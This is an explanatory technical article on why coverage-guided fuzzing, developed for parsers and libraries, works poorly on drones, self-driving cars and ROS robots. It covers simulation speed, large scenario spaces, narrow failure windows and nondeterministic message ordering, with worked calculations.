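# Fuzz testing of autonomous systems: why large search spaces and complex states make coverage-guided fuzzing hard

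## How coverage-guided fuzzing works and what an autonomous system is

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is an automated way to test software. A tool called a fuzzer runs a system on many generated or mutated inputs and checks for failures. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the most common kind today, the fuzzer also records which parts of the program's code each input executes. When an input reaches code that no earlier input has reached, the fuzzer saves it and makes new inputs from it.

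Coverage-guided fuzzing has found a very large number of bugs in software libraries and in parsers, which are programs that read structured data such as image files. It works much less well on autonomous systems, such as drones, robots and self-driving vehicles, which sense their surroundings and act without a person directing each move. This is mostly because the method depends on conditions that an image parser meets automatically but an autonomous system does not.

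### From random characters to AFL

Fuzzing got its name at the University of Wisconsin in the late 1980s, after a researcher logged in to his workstation over a telephone line during a storm. The rain put stray characters on the line, and they crashed ordinary Unix programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed up with an experiment, published in 1990 as *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program called fuzz that generates random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of Unix. Roughly 25 to 33 per cent of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the version.

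The oracle is the rule that determines whether a run counts as a failure. Miller and his co-authors used about the simplest oracle possible. They counted a run as a failure if the program crashed or looped forever, and they did not check whether the output of the other runs was correct. They thought of the procedure as a random walk through the states of a complicated machine. What happened inside the program on one walk did not affect the next.

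American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski wrote while at Google and first released in November 2013, made coverage guidance popular, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026). Other developers now maintain its successor, AFL++. Since 2016, Google has also run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz has found tens of thousands of bugs.

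### The loop

A coverage-guided fuzzer makes new inputs by mutating stored ones, called seeds. For an image library, the seeds might be a few small, valid image files. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury) presents the procedure of the fuzzer AFL as a short algorithm. The fuzzer picks a seed from a queue and decides how many mutants to make from it. It then makes and runs the mutants one at a time, sets aside any that crash the program, and adds to the queue any that made the program do something new. It repeats this with the next seed until someone stops it.

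Mutation is deliberately crude. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old description of the original AFL design, explains that the fuzzer first goes through the file in order, flipping bits, adding and subtracting small integers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest integer the machine can hold. The fuzzer then stacks random changes, deletes and inserts blocks, and splices stored inputs together. AFL mostly makes these changes without analyzing where they might lead, and guides the search afterwards by choosing which mutants to keep.

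To make that choice, the fuzzer needs a record of what each run did. Programmers divide code into basic blocks, stretches that always execute from top to bottom, and call a jump from one block to another an edge. Before testing starts, a special compiler gives every block a random number and inserts a few instructions at each branch point. On every jump, those instructions combine the current block's number with the previous block's number and use the result as an address in the edge bitmap, a table of 65,536 one-byte counters. They first shift the previous block's number by one bit so that a jump from A to B lands on a different counter from a jump from B to A. The fuzzer can compare the finished table with the results of all earlier runs in microseconds. Because the table is so small, two edges sometimes share a counter. About 7 per cent of edges collide in a program with 10,000 branches,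 and about 30 per cent in one with 50,000.

The fuzzer adds an input to its queue if the input executed an edge that no earlier input had, or executed a known edge a notably different number of times. AFL sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more, so an increase from one loop iteration to two counts as new but an increase from 47 to 48 does not. The fuzzer does not record the order in which edges run, so it discards an input that executes familiar edges in a new sequence unless one of the counts moves into a new range.

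Then there is the question of how much effort each seed deserves, which Böhme and his co-authors call its energy. Most mutants are wasted. When they ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a small tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program, 30 per cent of the paths had been taken by a single generated input, while a tenth of the paths had absorbed between a thousand and a hundred thousand inputs each. The heavily used paths were often the ones that reject invalid files. Their remedy, a modified AFL with the name AFLFast, computes the number of mutants p for a seed as

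p = min( (α/β) · 2^s / f , M )

where α is AFL's own score for the seed, β is a constant greater than one, s is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked the seed, f is the number of inputs so far that took the same path, and M is a ceiling. A new seed gets a brief trial. If its path stays rare, its share doubles with each visit; if mutants from everywhere keep ending up on that path, the share shrinks. In 24-hour runs on a set of Unix binary tools, AFLFast exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL did, and three more that AFL did not find at all. Böhme and his co-authors are careful to call this a gain in speed. The mutations are the same, so AFL should get to the same bugs eventually.

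A small test in the AFL++ documentation measures how much coverage feedback helps when fuzzing GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a file. The starting seed, a dummy text file, reached 163 edges, and blind fuzzing over a comparable number of cycles reached 265. Keeping inputs that executed new blocks raised the figure to 1,130, keeping those with new edges raised it to 2,070, and AFL's full rule, which uses both edges and their hit counts, raised it to 2,597. In a second test, which started from a valid patch file and used only the fuzzer's simplest mutations, the gap was much narrower, with guided fuzzing reaching 2,040 edges and blind fuzzing 1,409. These are the developer's own figures for one program. They suggest that guidance matters most when the seeds are poor, but the two tests are hard to compare strictly because the mutations also changed.

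### A four-byte example

Suppose a program reads four bytes and crashes only if they spell "bad!". Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^4 = 2^32 possible inputs. A fuzzer that draws them at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, which takes 99 days at 500 runs a second.

Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Any string that begins with "b" takes a branch that other strings do not. The fuzzer records a new edge, saves the string, and mutates the saved copy, so it does not have to find the "b" again. If the mutator always works on the right byte, each byte takes 256 tries on average. Because of the feedback, the tries for each byte are added instead of multiplied, so all four bytes take an average of 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

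A real mutator has no information about which byte to change. If it picks one of the four at random, the chance of progress on each try is 1/4 × 1/256, or one in 1,024, and the expected total number of runs rises to 4,096, which still takes only eight seconds at the same speed. The total also depends on scheduling. Böhme and colleagues calculate that a fuzzer which makes a fixed 65,536 mutants from every seed before moving on would need about 262,000 runs on this program, because it keeps mutating each seed long after that seed has produced its successor. Their schedule reduces this to about 4,000.

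A small change to the program removes this advantage. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a chapter of university course notes, includes a version that compares all four bytes at once as a single integer. This version has only two paths, so three correct bytes produce the same coverage as none, and the fuzzer again needs 4.3 billion tries. Real file formats contain such comparisons, especially checksums. Testers get around them by rewriting the check to compare one byte at a time or by removing it.

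Another approach is to measure how far an input is from switching a branch. *FOX* (She, Storek and colleagues, 2024) does this for branches that have an unexplored side. If a program tests whether x is at most 15 and the current input has x = 5, the distance to the other side is 16 − 5 = 11, and the mutator tries to reduce it to zero. FOX gained up to 26 per cent more coverage on average than AFL++ on a set of real-world programs chosen by the researchers, and up to about 7 per cent more on the standard FuzzBench programs. A fuzzer can therefore use a near miss, provided that it can calculate the distance from the code. A fuzzer guided by plain coverage can do so only if the programmer happened to split the path to the failure into small steps, each with its own branch.

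### Five conditions

The four-byte program is a toy example, but it shares several properties with the parsers and libraries on which fuzzing has worked so well, and the method depends on all of these properties.

Coverage-guided fuzzing depends on a large number of fast runs. The AFL user guide recommends more than 500 executions a second and warns that below 100 the job will probably take very long. In the guide's sample status screen, the main random stage had produced 1,903 new queue entries from 20 million runs, or about one for every 10,500. The yield also falls during a campaign because the fuzzer finds the easy edges first. She and her co-authors treat fuzzing as an optimisation problem in which the fuzzer must choose seeds to find the most new edges within a fixed budget for total running time. To save time, AFL by default cuts off any input that takes more than about five times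 as long as the program's normal run, on the reasoning that a one per cent gain in coverage is not worth a hundredfold slowdown.

Each run starts from the same state. A system's state is all the values, in software and in the physical world, that determine how it responds to its next input. AFL loads the program once, pauses it just before it begins work, and clones the paused copy for each test, so changes that one input makes to the program's memory don't carry over to the next run. A faster mode feeds many inputs to a single process, which requires the tester to reset the program's state between them. The user guide warns that an incomplete reset may waste most of the fuzzing effort.

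Coverage-guided fuzzing relies on the same input taking the same path through the program each time. If the path can vary, the fuzzer cannot distinguish new edges caused by its mutations from those caused by chance, and it fills its queue with seeds that do nothing special. AFL therefore reports a stability score, the share of its coverage map that behaves consistently across repeated runs. Most targets score 100 per cent. Programs with several threads running at once in a semi-random order may score lower. According to the guide, this is harmless down to about 90 per cent.

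A crash is easy to recognize and is a failure in any program, whatever its purpose, so Miller and colleagues could test 88 utilities without writing down what each was supposed to do.

The assumption that new code tends to mean new behaviour is the weakest of the five, even for ordinary software. A fuzzer cannot find a bug in code that it never executes, so reaching more code is useful, but executing a line once does not test everything the line can do. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which critical bugs survived years of fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz. In one of them, the GStreamer multimedia framework, an auditor found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. Such bugs can survive partly because the fuzzer never reached the code, but the auditor concludes that better coverage alone is often not enough.

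### The parts of an autonomous system

An autonomous system works in a cycle that engineers call a closed loop. Sensors take measurements, perception software turns them into an estimate of the situation, planning software decides what to do, and actuators such as motors or brakes carry out the decision. The action changes the world or the system's place in it, which changes what the sensors measure next.

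An autonomous quadcopter might be programmed to fly to a point sixty metres away and land. Its gyroscopes, accelerometers, barometer and satellite receiver each measure part of its motion, with some noise. One software component merges these readings into an estimate of position, speed and tilt, another plans a path, and a controller converts the path into speeds for the four motors, many times a second. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the estimate shifts, the controller tilts the drone into the wind, and the next readings reflect both the gust and the correction.

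A self-driving car has the same parts on a larger scale. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and another stage predicts where those objects are going. The planner picks a trajectory for the next few seconds, and the controller turns it into steering, throttle and braking. The car's surroundings also respond to it. A driver in the next lane may brake because the car has begun to pull out, which changes the situation the car must then deal with.

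The software of an autonomous system is seldom a single program. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, explains the usual structure using a robot waiter built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework. A ROS application consists of nodes, which are separate programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. One node publishes the laser scanner's readings on a named channel, called a topic. A second node subscribes to that topic, combines the readings with data from the wheels, and publishes an estimate of the robot's position, which the navigation software uses to avoid obstacles. The nodes update at different rates, and none of them waits for the whole system to finish a step. The drone's position estimator and path planner could be two such nodes, as could the car's pedestrian detector and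 the planner that brakes for pedestrians.

To test such a system, engineers mostly connect it to a simulator, a program that imitates the real world. Among the papers that Chur and colleagues classed as dealing with the test environment, 43 were about simulation and 13 about real-world trials. The simulator advances time in small steps. At each step it calculates what the sensors would measure, sends those readings to the software under test, receives the software's commands, and moves the simulated vehicle accordingly. A high-fidelity simulator is slow because it models physics and sensor data in detail, including rendered camera images for a car. Low-fidelity simulators run fast by simplifying the physics, the sensor data or both. For example, one might skip the images and give the planner a ready-made list of nearby objects.

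The closed loop also changes what a test input is. A tester can write an image file for a parser in advance, but not the full stream of sensor readings for a drone flight, because later readings depend on how the drone responds to earlier ones. The tester can instead fix the scenario in advance: the map, the mission, the other actors and their movements, the weather and the system's settings. For the quadcopter, a scenario might be a yard with a wall across the direct route, a landing point behind the wall, a steady wind of five metres a second, and a limit on how far the drone may tilt. For the car, it might be a junction in rain, an instruction to turn left, an oncoming van at 50 kilometres an hour, and a pedestrian who steps off the kerb two seconds after the car starts to move.

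The basic fuzzing loop carries over to autonomous systems. A seed is a stored scenario, a mutation moves the wall by a metre or has the pedestrian step out half a second earlier, and a run is one complete simulated flight or drive. The fuzzer can still record edges, in each node if necessary, and keep the scenarios that reach new code. But all five conditions hold less well than they do for a parser. Each run takes far more computing time, and the starting state is harder to restore. The same scenario can turn out differently when repeated, many failures don't crash the program, and reaching new code is a weaker sign of new behaviour.

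## The size of the input space and the time one test takes

A parser usually takes one file as input, while an autonomous system takes many inputs at once, and they keep changing for as long as the vehicle moves. In *FuzzSense*, Roberts, Teply and colleagues (2025) sort fuzzers for self-driving software by what they alter: the sensor data, the vehicle's dynamics (how it moves), the scenario, or the simulator's settings. Most existing tools alter only one of these. FuzzSense is a framework for running several such tools together.

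### What a tester can vary

Sensor data gives a fuzzer the largest input space, because the fuzzer could in principle alter every point of every lidar scan for the whole drive. Roberts and colleagues use a much smaller space. Their lidar fuzzer adds a patch of false points in front of the car, described by a few numbers for its centre, distance, intensity and spread. The patch stays the same throughout a drive. They tested the fuzzer on Autoware.Universe, a version of the open-source driving software Autoware. A patch beside the lane had no unsafe effect, one nearer the middle of the car's path made the car slow down, and one close in front made it stop and stay stopped. These few numbers were enough to expose a weakness, but a fuzzer limited to them can't test, for example, false points that appear for half a second and vanish.

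Drone inputs are usually divided into configuration parameters, which users set to tune the drone; commands, which users send to it; and environmental factors, such as wind and sensor noise. In *PGFUZZ*, Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) counted the inputs of each type for the flight-control programs ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. Their fuzzer, PGFuzz, searches for violations of written safety rules. It first discards inputs that are irrelevant to those rules or that the simulator does not support.

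| Flight software | Configuration parameters | Commands | Environmental factors | Inputs left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot 4.0.3 | 1,140 | 58 | 168 | 359 |
| PX4 | 579 | 66 | 30 | 219 |
| Paparazzi | 82 | 116 | 8 | 97 |

The filtering helps, but it has a price. When Kim and colleagues drew inputs at random from the full lists, they found 36 bugs across the three programs. Drawing at random from the filtered lists gave 63. Drawing only from the discarded inputs still gave 21, and a search of the filtered lists would miss those. (All of the bugs in this comparison were floating-point exceptions, a kind of arithmetic error that crashes the program.)

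In *ADGFUZZ*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a newer, larger count of more than 4,000 configuration parameters and simulation variables, plus 164 commands, for ArduCopter, the ArduPilot version for multirotor drones. The two papers may use different counting methods, so the difference is not a measure of growth. The researchers also point out that inputs overlap. For example, one ArduCopter parameter reshapes the throttle curve while a command sets the throttle directly, and the two can conflict.

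Most work on fuzzing self-driving cars varies the driving scenario. DriveFuzz, which Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) present in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, varies the start and end of the trip, eight aspects of the weather and patches of slippery road, and it can add any number of vehicles and pedestrians. Each slippery patch has a position, a size and a friction value. Each vehicle or pedestrian has a starting point, a destination, a speed, a trajectory and one of four styles of movement, from lawful driving to travelling in a straight line regardless of traffic.

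### Counting the combinations

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) has far fewer of these choices, which makes it easier to see how quickly they multiply. It tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, by changing only what nearby cars do. According to the DriveFuzz team, who read AV-Fuzzer's source code, there are two such cars, they always start from the same positions, and the drive has five time slices. In each slice, each car can go straight, move to the left lane or move to the right lane.

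That makes ten choices with three options each, so there are

3^(2 × 5) = 3^10 = 59,049

combinations. DriveFuzz takes 150 seconds per run on average. At that speed, one simulator would need about 102 days to try them all. At the 3.6 minutes that Li and colleagues report for their own simulations, it would need 148 days.

This count leaves out the target speeds that AV-Fuzzer also gives the other cars, which range from 0 to 41 metres a second. If a tester allowed just ten speeds, about 16 kilometres an hour apart, each car would have 3 × 10 = 30 options in each slice, and the total would be 30^10, or about 590 trillion combinations. Testing them all at 150 seconds each would take about 2.8 billion years.

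With c options per car in each slice, n cars and t slices, there are c^(n × t) combinations, so the total grows exponentially with both the number of cars and the number of slices. Even a third car limited to the three manoeuvres, with no choice of speed, raises the number of combinations from 59,049 to 3^15, or about 14.3 million, and the time needed to test them all from 102 days to 68 years.

How hard a system is to fuzz depends on how large its input space is compared with the number of tests a fuzzer can run, and on how much information each test provides. The size of the input space alone doesn't explain why autonomous systems are hard to fuzz. A 1,000-byte file has 256^1,000 possible contents, vastly more than 30^10, yet fuzzers often find bugs in parsers that read such files, without trying every input.

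### How many tests fit in a day

At 150 seconds per run, one simulator completes 576 runs a day. Chromium's *Efficient Fuzzing Guide*, written for developers of the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, recommends at least 1,000 runs a second. That rate gives 86.4 million runs a day, 150,000 times as many as the simulator completes.

A thousand runs a second is not unusual. The sample output in Chromium's guide shows 5,333, and the sample status screen in AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* shows about 890. An example in AFL++'s benchmark instructions reaches about 1.18 million a second, using all of a machine's processor cores on a test program set up for speed.

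An ordinary fuzzer with coverage feedback finds the crash in the four-byte program in about eight seconds. The same search would take seven days at 150 seconds a run. AFL's sample status screen shows about one new queue entry per 10,500 runs, and a simulator would need 18 days for each entry at that rate. A scenario fuzzer with such a low yield would be useless in practice, so it has to get more out of each run than AFL does.

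Making the fuzzer itself faster would add few runs, because simulation takes most of the time. In DriveFuzz, simulation accounted for 94 per cent of the time. The fuzzer's own work (including mutation, checking for failures, scoring and logging) took the other 6 per cent, or about nine seconds per run. Even if that work took no time, the total would rise only from 576 runs a day to about 613. Most of the 141 seconds of simulation in each run is spent on the drive itself. Some runs are shorter because DriveFuzz stops them as soon as it detects a failure.

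Taking measurements during a run can slow it down too. Li and colleagues had to pause the simulator each time they calculated how close the car was to an accident, so they did this only four times a second.

More recent high-fidelity simulators are still slow by the standards of ordinary fuzzing. In the FuzzSense experiments, the AWSIM simulator ran at about 30 frames a second on a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card. At that rate, a drive of 1,800 frames takes a minute, plus the time to set up the scenario and start the driving software.

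Some much faster simulators advance a large batch of simplified traffic scenes together on a graphics processor. They can help a great deal with testing a planner, but not with testing the perception software, because they leave out the camera images and lidar scans it needs. A failure in the simplified scene may also not occur in the detailed one. Even a simulator a million times faster than DriveFuzz's would take 2,800 years to try all 30^10 combinations.

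### Scenarios that have to make sense

An image parser should handle any sequence of bytes without crashing, so every mutant is a fair test. Mutating a driving scenario, however, can produce an invalid test. If a mutation puts two cars in the same place, or makes a pedestrian appear out of nowhere one metre in front of the bumper, the resulting collision can't be used to judge the driving software.

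DriveFuzz therefore starts a test only after the simulator has loaded all the objects, so none can appear midway. Vehicles and pedestrians must start at least a few metres apart and must not overlap with buildings or traffic lights. DriveFuzz also limits speeds, for example to 20 miles an hour for the other vehicles and 6 for pedestrians. If a new position breaks the spacing rule, the fuzzer draws another at random and checks again.

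On average this took 300 retries per run, and in an extreme case it took 2,000. Each retry takes almost no time, because it needs only a few random numbers and a geometric check. All the retries are part of the 6 per cent. DriveFuzz runs the check before the simulation. If it had to simulate each of those 300 rejected scenarios for 150 seconds to find out that it was invalid, it would spend twelve and a half hours on rejects for every useful test.

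A fuzzer can also avoid generating invalid scenarios in the first place. AutoFuzz, from *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), builds its scenes according to the grammar of the simulator's programming interface, the rules for which objects and settings can go together.

Drone fuzzers have the same problem. ArduPilot's simulator has a setting that scales the engine's power. When PGFuzz set it to zero, the engine stopped and the drone broke a safety rule. The flight software was not at fault, so Kim and colleagues excluded that setting and others like it. They also restricted inputs that made the drone fly too acrobatically.

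Any rule of this kind can also exclude real dangers. With the example limits above, DriveFuzz can't generate a car that comes up from behind at 60 miles an hour. Its rules also exclude a pedestrian who stands still until the car is close and then jumps out. Kim and colleagues left this case out on purpose because no driver could avoid the collision. That is reasonable if the aim is to find faults in the software. But somebody has to decide in advance which accidents count as avoidable, and if the rules exclude an avoidable accident by mistake, more testing under the same rules won't find it.

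### Narrow windows in continuous ranges

A fuzzer can try every value of a byte. But a distance or a wind speed can take any value in a range, so the tester has to choose which values to try and may miss a failure that occurs only at values between them.

DriveFuzz found a bug in Autoware that caused a collision only when an obstacle was between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting position, a range of 66 centimetres. The obstacle partly blocked a junction where the car was turning. The perception software measured the distance to the obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planner treated the car as a point with no width. The car turned as if there were room, and the edge of its bumper hit the obstacle. A tester who placed the obstacle at every even number of metres would try 14 and 16 and miss the collision.

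Random sampling finds a single window of this size fairly quickly. If the obstacle can be anywhere along a 50-metre stretch, the chance of hitting the window is 0.66/50, or about 1 in 76. Failures that require several conditions at once take much longer to find. As an illustration, suppose that k independent parameters each have a 50-metre range, and each has to fall in its own 66-centimetre window in the same run. The expected number of runs is then (50/0.66)^k.

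| Parameters that must all be right | Expected runs | Time at 150 seconds a run | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 3 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| 2 | 5,739 | 10 days | 6 seconds |
| 3 | about 435,000 | 2 years | 7 minutes |
| 4 | about 33 million | 157 years | 9 hours |

These are averages, and a tester may need longer. To have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the three-parameter failure at least once, a tester needs about three times the average, or roughly six years of simulation.

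Feedback would shorten the search a lot if it rewarded partial success, as it did in the four-byte program. Code coverage probably doesn't do that here. The planner is likely to run the same code for an obstacle at 14.5 metres as for one at 14.7, so coverage would not show that the fuzzer was getting close.

Most of the bugs in these papers were much easier to trigger than such narrow failures. The real Autoware bug depended only on where the obstacle was, so it belongs in the first row of the table. Kim and colleagues judged that a wide range of inputs could trigger 28 of the 30 bugs they found in driving software. Any vehicle or pedestrian approaching from behind or from the side could trigger some of them, whatever the weather.

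The drone results are similar. ArduPilot accepts values from 0 to 1,080 for the limit on how fast the drone may roll, but any value below 100 makes the drone unstable and it crashes. A random value from the permitted range has about a 1 in 11 chance of being that low. Of the 156 bugs that PGFuzz found, 132 required only one type of input: parameters alone, commands alone or environmental factors alone. Only one bug required all three. (One type can still mean several inputs, such as two parameters that conflict.)

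Fuzzers for autonomous systems run slowly, but they can find bugs in relatively few runs. DriveFuzz found all its bugs in about a week on a server running four simulators at once, so it can't have completed many more than 16,000 runs. An ordinary fuzzer would complete that many in 16 seconds. *SAFLITE* (Zhu, Skapars and colleagues, 2024) names vast search spaces as a central difficulty in fuzzing autonomous systems, but it also reports that PGFuzz needed only 269 rounds to find a case where PX4 failed to hold a drone in place.

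A tool that can do only 16,000 runs, though, will mostly find failures with wide windows, however many narrow ones exist. If Autoware had a bug like the one in the table's third row, 16,000 random runs would have less than a 4 per cent chance of hitting it. We can therefore infer little from the list of known bugs about how many narrow ones remain.

AV-Fuzzer found 59 safety violations in Apollo over 200 hours. Li and colleagues sorted them into five types, all of which had appeared in the first 20 hours, and they interpret this as a sign that the search was saturated. That may be right for two cars on two stretches of road, but a search can also stop finding new types of failure because its inputs are too limited to produce them.

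Engineers in industry seem to regard some other testing problems as worse than the size of the space. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at a large car company to list their open questions about testing and had five of them rate the list. The question of how to handle the "infinite state space of test scenarios" scored 3.20 out of 5. The question of how to establish that a simulation is credible scored 4.20, and two questions about testing end-to-end driving systems scored 4.40 each. This is only weak evidence, since it comes from five raters at one company.

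### What more machines can do

Simulated drives don't depend on one another, so they are easy to run in parallel. Kim and colleagues recommend using more or faster graphics processors to deal with slow simulation, and this works for many purposes. With 100 simulators, testing AV-Fuzzer's 59,049 combinations would take about a day instead of 102 days. Finding the three-parameter failure in the table would take eight days on average instead of two years. A company that can pay for the machines can run either search routinely.

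Running the tests on 100 machines divides the search time by 100, but each additional parameter in the table multiplies it by 76. The 100 machines therefore offset roughly one more parameter, and offsetting two would take nearly 6,000 machines. For the 30^10 combinations of manoeuvres and speeds, 100 machines reduce the search time from 2.8 billion years to 28 million.

Guided search is also harder to split across machines than random search. DriveFuzz makes a group of mutants, runs them, and builds the next group from the mutant that drove worst. It could run all the mutants in a group at the same time, but it can't start the next group until it has those results. Ten groups will therefore take at least ten times as long as one drive, however many machines there are.

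The only way to reduce the exponent is to vary fewer things, as AV-Fuzzer does, but then the fuzzer cannot find some failures. Kim and colleagues, comparing their own tool, DriveFuzz, with a rival, calculate that AV-Fuzzer's design would miss 26 of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found. Some of those misses have other causes, such as AV-Fuzzer checking only for collisions between vehicles. But a fuzzer that never puts a slippery patch on the road will not find the bug in which a car spins its wheels on one, keeps applying more power, and lurches out of control when it reaches dry ground.

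## States that depend on history, other programs and the environment

A vehicle's response to a scenario depends on its state when each event happens, and that state builds up during the run. Researchers have a compact notation for this in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process.

### The next state depends on the last one

Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues, in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, model such a system as a series of short time steps. At step t the system has a state x_t, the controller issues a command u_t, and the outside world adds a disturbance w_t, such as a gust. The sensors produce a measurement y_t. Spelled out slightly more fully than in their version, the model is

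x_(t+1) = F(x_t, u_t, w_t)

y_t = h(x_t)

u_t = g(y_t)

F stands for the physics, h for the sensors and g for the controller. The controller receives only the sensor readings y_t, not the state x_t, so if a sensor is wrong, the command will suit a situation that the vehicle isn't in. The state includes any data the software has stored as well as the vehicle's position and speed.

Even if the tester fixes the starting state x_0, the run still depends on w_0, w_1, and so on up to the last step. The test input is therefore a sequence, and each element acts on a state that depends on all the earlier elements.

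Suppose a drone is hovering 2.3 metres from a wall. Each gust pushes it 2 metres towards the wall, and every second the controller corrects half of the offset it measures. A single gust is harmless, because the drone moves 2 metres from its starting position and then returns to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 metres. A second gust n seconds after the first would push it to 2 + 2 × 0.5^n metres. That is 3 metres after a one-second gap and 2.5 after two seconds, so the drone hits the wall, but only 2.25 after three seconds, so it misses. Whether the same second gust causes a crash therefore depends on how recently the first one came.

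This makes mutation less predictable than in the four-byte program, where a fuzzer that had found the "b" could change the later bytes and keep its progress. With a flight, a fuzzer can keep its progress if it changes only the end of the sequence. But if it changes the first gust, the drone is in a different position when each later gust hits, and the rest of the sequence may no longer produce the behavior that made the seed worth saving. Sheikhi and colleagues changed their fuzzer's mutation strategy to account for this causal order.

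### How many states there are

Suppose a tester describes a drone's state with ten variables: altitude, forward speed, climb rate, roll, pitch, heading, battery charge, wind speed, throttle position and distance to the nearest obstacle. Dividing each into ten bins gives 10^10 combinations. Even if every run visited 1,000 new combinations, one simulator completing 576 runs a day would need about 48 years to visit them all.

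Many of the combinations can't occur. For example, a drone can't be parked on the ground and climbing at full speed. If only one per cent were reachable, the same simulator would need about six months. But nobody knows in advance which ones are reachable, so a tester who has visited 50 million combinations can't tell whether that is half of the reachable ones or only half of one per cent of them.

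Few bugs depend on all ten variables, so finding one is often easier than the count suggests. A bug that depends on two of them occupies one of 100 combinations, and a fuzzer will probably find it soon. But the count also leaves out some of the difficulty, because two states in the same bin can behave differently. The Autoware collision needed an obstacle within a 66-centimetre range, so a bin five metres wide would group states that cause the collision with states that don't.

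### A command that is wrong only in Hold mode

Zhu and colleagues describe a failure in PX4 that depends on the drone's flight mode, the setting that determines how the software flies it. The drone was hovering in Hold mode when the fuzzer sent it a reposition command, which tells a drone to go to a new location. The drone began to move northwest, but PX4 continued to report Hold mode.

In a mode that allows travel, the same movement would be the correct response. It broke a rule here only because a drone in Hold is supposed to stay where it is. To find the failure, a fuzzer has to put the drone into Hold, send the command while it is still there, and compare the reported mode with the drone's movement. Leaving out any of these steps makes the run look normal. (A developer might reply that the command is meant to move the point at which the drone hovers. If so, the rule is at fault and the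 software is not.)

Code coverage would probably not have helped find this failure. A fuzzer that had already tried Hold mode, and had sent a reposition command in another mode, would have executed most of the code involved. The failure occurred only when the two were combined, and AFL's edge table has no entry for that combination unless a branch in the code tests for it.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault with a parachute. PX4 switched to ACRO, an acrobatic flight mode in which the safety rules forbid parachute deployment. It then obeyed a command to deploy the parachute, and the drone crashed. One parachute rule in their set of test cases has four conditions: the motors are armed, the drone is not in FLIP or ACRO mode, it is not climbing, and it is above a minimum altitude. Four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations, and the software should obey the command in only one. To test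 the rule fully, a fuzzer also has to bring the drone into each reachable one of the other 15 and check that the software rejects the command.

### Messages that arrive in a different order

A robot's state is spread over many nodes, and each node works with whatever messages have reached it so far. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System. A camera node takes an image every 10 milliseconds, a detector looks for objects in it, and a planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds based on the latest objects found. In one run, the planner's command at 40 milliseconds uses image 3. In another run with the same inputs, the detector takes slightly longer, so the planner uses image 2. A car at 30 metres a second travels 30 centimetres in the 10 milliseconds between those images.

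Messages can also arrive in an order that describes something that never happened. *Xronos* (Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in Autoware.Auto, a version of Autoware built on ROS 2, where one topic carries the car's gear and another its speed. When the car changes direction, the vehicle interface sends four messages: gear "drive", a positive speed, gear "reverse", and a negative speed. ROS 2 keeps the order within each topic but not between topics, so the planner can receive the four messages in six orders. In one of them, the negative speed arrives before the new gear, and the car appears to the planner to be rolling backwards in drive.

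Bateni and colleagues sent the sequence 300,000 times at each of several rates. Without extra load, a test for this false state would pass 99.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, if each simulated drive included one gear change, a tester would see the problem about once in 500 drives, or once in 21 hours at DriveFuzz's speed. Under heavy load, wrong orderings were about a hundred times as common.

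The developer has to decide how the planner should handle a state that falsely shows the car rolling backwards in drive. If the planner treats this state as an error, tests will occasionally fail when nothing is wrong. If it ignores the state, it will also miss a car that really is rolling backwards.

The number of possible message orders grows quickly. Two topics with m and n messages can interleave in (m + n)! / (m! n!) ways, which is 6 for two messages each and 184,756 for ten each. An ordinary scenario doesn't specify the order, so the fuzzer can't control it. According to Chur and colleagues, some robot fuzzers, including ROZZ and RoboFuzz, also use mutations that involve time.

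Another solution is to remove the variation. Huang and colleagues make every component read its inputs and write its outputs at times fixed in advance, however long the computation takes. If each component's own code is deterministic, the same inputs then always produce the same behaviour, as coverage-guided fuzzing requires. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) reports a fixed order of execution on a reference version of Autoware. But if the robot in the field still runs on ordinary ROS 2, the tests cover only one of the execution orders that may occur.

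Bugs of this kind occur in real projects. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 121 bugs in how parts of a robot work together, drawn from ten open-source projects. Poor synchronisation caused 12 of them and mishandled states caused 7. In one, a navigation node received a new map and freed the memory holding the old one. If a laser scan arrived at the wrong moment, another part of the node read the freed memory and the program crashed. In another, a camera driver crashed when it received a request to start a camera that was already running.

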